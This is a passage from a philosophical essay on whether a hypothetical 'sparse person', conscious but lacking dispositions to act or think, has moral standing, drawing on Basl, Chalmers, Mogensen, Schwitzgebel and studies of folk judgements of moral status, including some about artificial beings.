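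Basl then considers a dog that someone hits with a sledgehammer. The dog has a sensation of pain, and it also suffers, which he understands as having an aversive attitude towards its own mental state. To find out which of these matters, he imagines a being with the sensation but no capacity for the attitude. Causing the sensation wouldn't harm this being, because the being couldn't care. Letting it remember the sensation wouldn't change that. He concludes that sensation alone doesn't give a being psychological interests, whereas a capacity for attitudes towards its experiences does.

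In the sensory version, the sparse person is like the being that can't care. She sees more colours, but she doesn't care whether she sees them. In the feeling version, she has psychological interests if disliking a pain counts as an attitude. Basl seems to allow this, since he says newborns count morally even if they have little more than sensations and basic attitudes towards those sensations.

An objective list of goods that includes authenticity may not give the person in the sensory version another kind of interest. Basl accepts that a man whose wife is secretly unfaithful may have a worse life than one whose wife is faithful, even if he wouldn't care about the infidelity. But Basl thinks authenticity can improve a life only if the person has certain capacities, such as the ability to understand what authenticity is. The sparse person lacks that ability, and it isn't clear what would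 make her life authentic or inauthentic.

The sparse person does have interests of another kind. Basl thinks sunlight is good for a maple tree because the tree's parts work towards its survival and reproduction. A human body is organised in a similar way, so food and a healthy heart are good for her body in the same sense. But she would have these interests even if she were unconscious. By Basl's reasoning, a vacuum cleaner has such interests too, because its designers gave its parts a purpose. He argues that we can ignore these interests in machines when deciding what to do.

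### Some standing and full standing

Chalmers tentatively suggests that any consciousness is enough for partial moral standing, and that conscious thought is necessary and sufficient for the full standing of a person. On this proposal, the sparse person has partial standing in the feeling and sensory versions. She has full standing in the blocked version, because there she thinks as richly as anyone.

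Mogensen explains the difference using the philosopher Warren Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality. The morality of humanity concerns other beings' welfare. It is why we should relieve a dog's pain, for example. The morality of respect concerns rational agents' authority to run their own lives, even unwisely. If your vegan housemate isn't getting enough protein and you secretly add small amounts of meat to her stew, you wrong her even if the meat is good for her health.

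To show that the two can come apart, Mogensen describes an agent called Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. Four things are together enough to make her autonomous:

- She can reflect rationally on what to do and act accordingly.
- Her judgements about what is worth doing are reasonably accurate and coherent.
- She is good at finding out the relevant facts.
- Nobody has manipulated her in a way that undermines her control over her own mind.

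Mogensen thinks that if Artemis has no feelings, nothing can benefit or harm her, but it would still be wrong to kill her or interfere with her choices.

The sparse person is nearly the opposite of Artemis and meets at most the last of the four conditions. Mogensen doesn't claim that every autonomous agent must meet all four, but someone who never considers what to do seems unable to govern herself on any account of autonomy.

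| Being | Does the morality of humanity protect her? | Does the morality of respect protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse person, blocked version | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse person, feeling version | Yes | No |
| Sparse person, sensory version | No, if welfare requires affect | No |
| Artemis without feelings | No, if welfare requires affect | Yes |

Being outside the morality of respect would matter more in some situations than in others. If the sparse person has a headache, we should give her a pill, and we don't have to worry about overriding her wishes. Her pain can count as much as an equally bad pain of Nora's.

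Mogensen points out that, except perhaps in extreme cases, killing someone seems equally wrong whether she is young or old, happy or depressed. He thinks autonomy explains this better than how much good she would lose. If autonomy is the only explanation, the wrongness of killing the sparse person could vary with how pleasant her future would have been. It would then be worse to kill Maya, who has years of cello music ahead of her, than a woman who faces mild headaches and few pleasures. Many people would find this hard to accept about any human being.

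### The objection from severe cognitive disability

Basing full standing on rational agency also seems to exclude some actual human beings. Newborns and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't reflect on their choices. Yet Schwitzgebel (2023) notes in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that most philosophers think they deserve no less moral regard than ordinary adults.

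These people have more dispositions than a sparse person. Someone with a severe cognitive disability may recognise her father's voice, push away food she dislikes and laugh when a favourite song comes on. Even a newborn turns towards a breast and settles when someone holds her. But if human beings can have full moral standing without rational agency, the sparse person's lack of it may not count against her.

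Schwitzgebel describes views that keep the link between full standing and rational agency but require only the right kind of potential for rational thought. This works well for newborns, most of whom will grow up to reason. It is less convincing for an adult whose disability is permanent, unless her potential includes what she could have done if her brain had developed differently. By that standard, two sparse women who were exactly alike and felt the same pain could differ in standing because of their histories. A woman who lost her other dispositions through an illness before birth could have full standing, while one who came from a species of sparse people could not.

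Another reply is that all human beings have full standing because they are human. The sparse person would then qualify however little she thought or felt. But Basl argues that aliens who were otherwise like us would matter as much as we do, and that a chimpanzee whose abilities were enhanced to equal ours would deserve equal protection. These examples show that a being doesn't have to be human to have full standing. Being human could still be enough, although it would be odd for species to matter so much in the sparse person's case and not at all in the alien's or the chimpanzee's.

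Rational agency may be just one of several sources of full standing. Mogensen's argument is compatible with this, since it requires only that autonomy be sufficient for standing. The sparse person's standing then depends on what the other sources are. If one of them is the capacity to feel joy and distress, she has full standing in the feeling version. If it is the capacity to love people and respond to them, her claim is weaker, because although she might feel warmth when she hears her friend's voice, she doesn't turn round, miss her friend or wonder how she is.

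Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI system with a fully human-like range of conscious capacities and experiences would be a person. This supports giving full standing to the blocked person, whose conscious life includes everything an ordinary person's does. In the other two versions, the sparse person has a narrower range of experience, though it may be as vivid as anyone's. She has human-like sensation, and perhaps feeling, but doesn't experience reasoning, deciding or planning.

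### What people base moral standing on

Psychologists and philosophers have also studied how ordinary people decide which beings have moral standing. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) report experiments on two possible cues, which they define as Experience (the capacity to feel pain and pleasure) and Agency (complexity of cognition and lifestyle). They conclude that people's judgements depend importantly on both cues and that the two are independent. Theriault and Young (2014) contrast this conclusion with earlier research, which linked moral rights almost entirely to Experience and used Agency mainly to explain judgements of responsibility.

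If Sytsma and Machery are right, we should expect people to grant the sparse person some standing in the feeling version, because she has a great deal of Experience, but less than they grant an ordinary woman, who also has Agency. In the sensory version, we should expect them to grant her very little standing on the basis of either Experience or Agency. Her senses work perfectly, but she feels no pain or pleasure, so she has no Experience as Sytsma and Machery define it.

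Their results are less useful for deciding whether people are right. Sytsma and Machery suggest that philosophers who emphasise feeling and those who emphasise rational agency each draw on one of the two cues. If so, a philosophical theory's agreement with common intuitions isn't independent evidence for the theory, because those intuitions helped to produce it.

People might not divide morality as Quinn does. The philosopher Robert Nozick considered the idea that we may sacrifice an animal for the greater good but not a human being, and many writers have assumed that this is the common-sense view. Kahane and Caviola, in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, review evidence that people also object to sacrificing animals for the greater good. If so, they might object to sacrificing the sparse person in the feeling version, even though she isn't autonomous. Someone who thought it wrong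 to make one dog suffer to spare five others would probably object to doing the same to her.

A direct test would need to vary sensation, feeling, thought and action separately. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Intelligences*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis used a method that could be adapted for this, called a conjoint experiment. Online, 1,163 participants judged descriptions of artificial beings, such as robots and virtual assistants, that differed in several features at once, and the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the judgments. A similar study could describe women who all feel pain but differ in whether they avoid it, think about it or make plans.

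Participants might still have trouble believing the descriptions. *Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* points out that people have to infer one another's inner states from observable signs such as behaviour and physiology. If participants are told that a woman is in agony but does nothing about it, they may imagine that she longs for help, or doubt that she is in pain at all. In either case, they would no longer be judging the sparse person.
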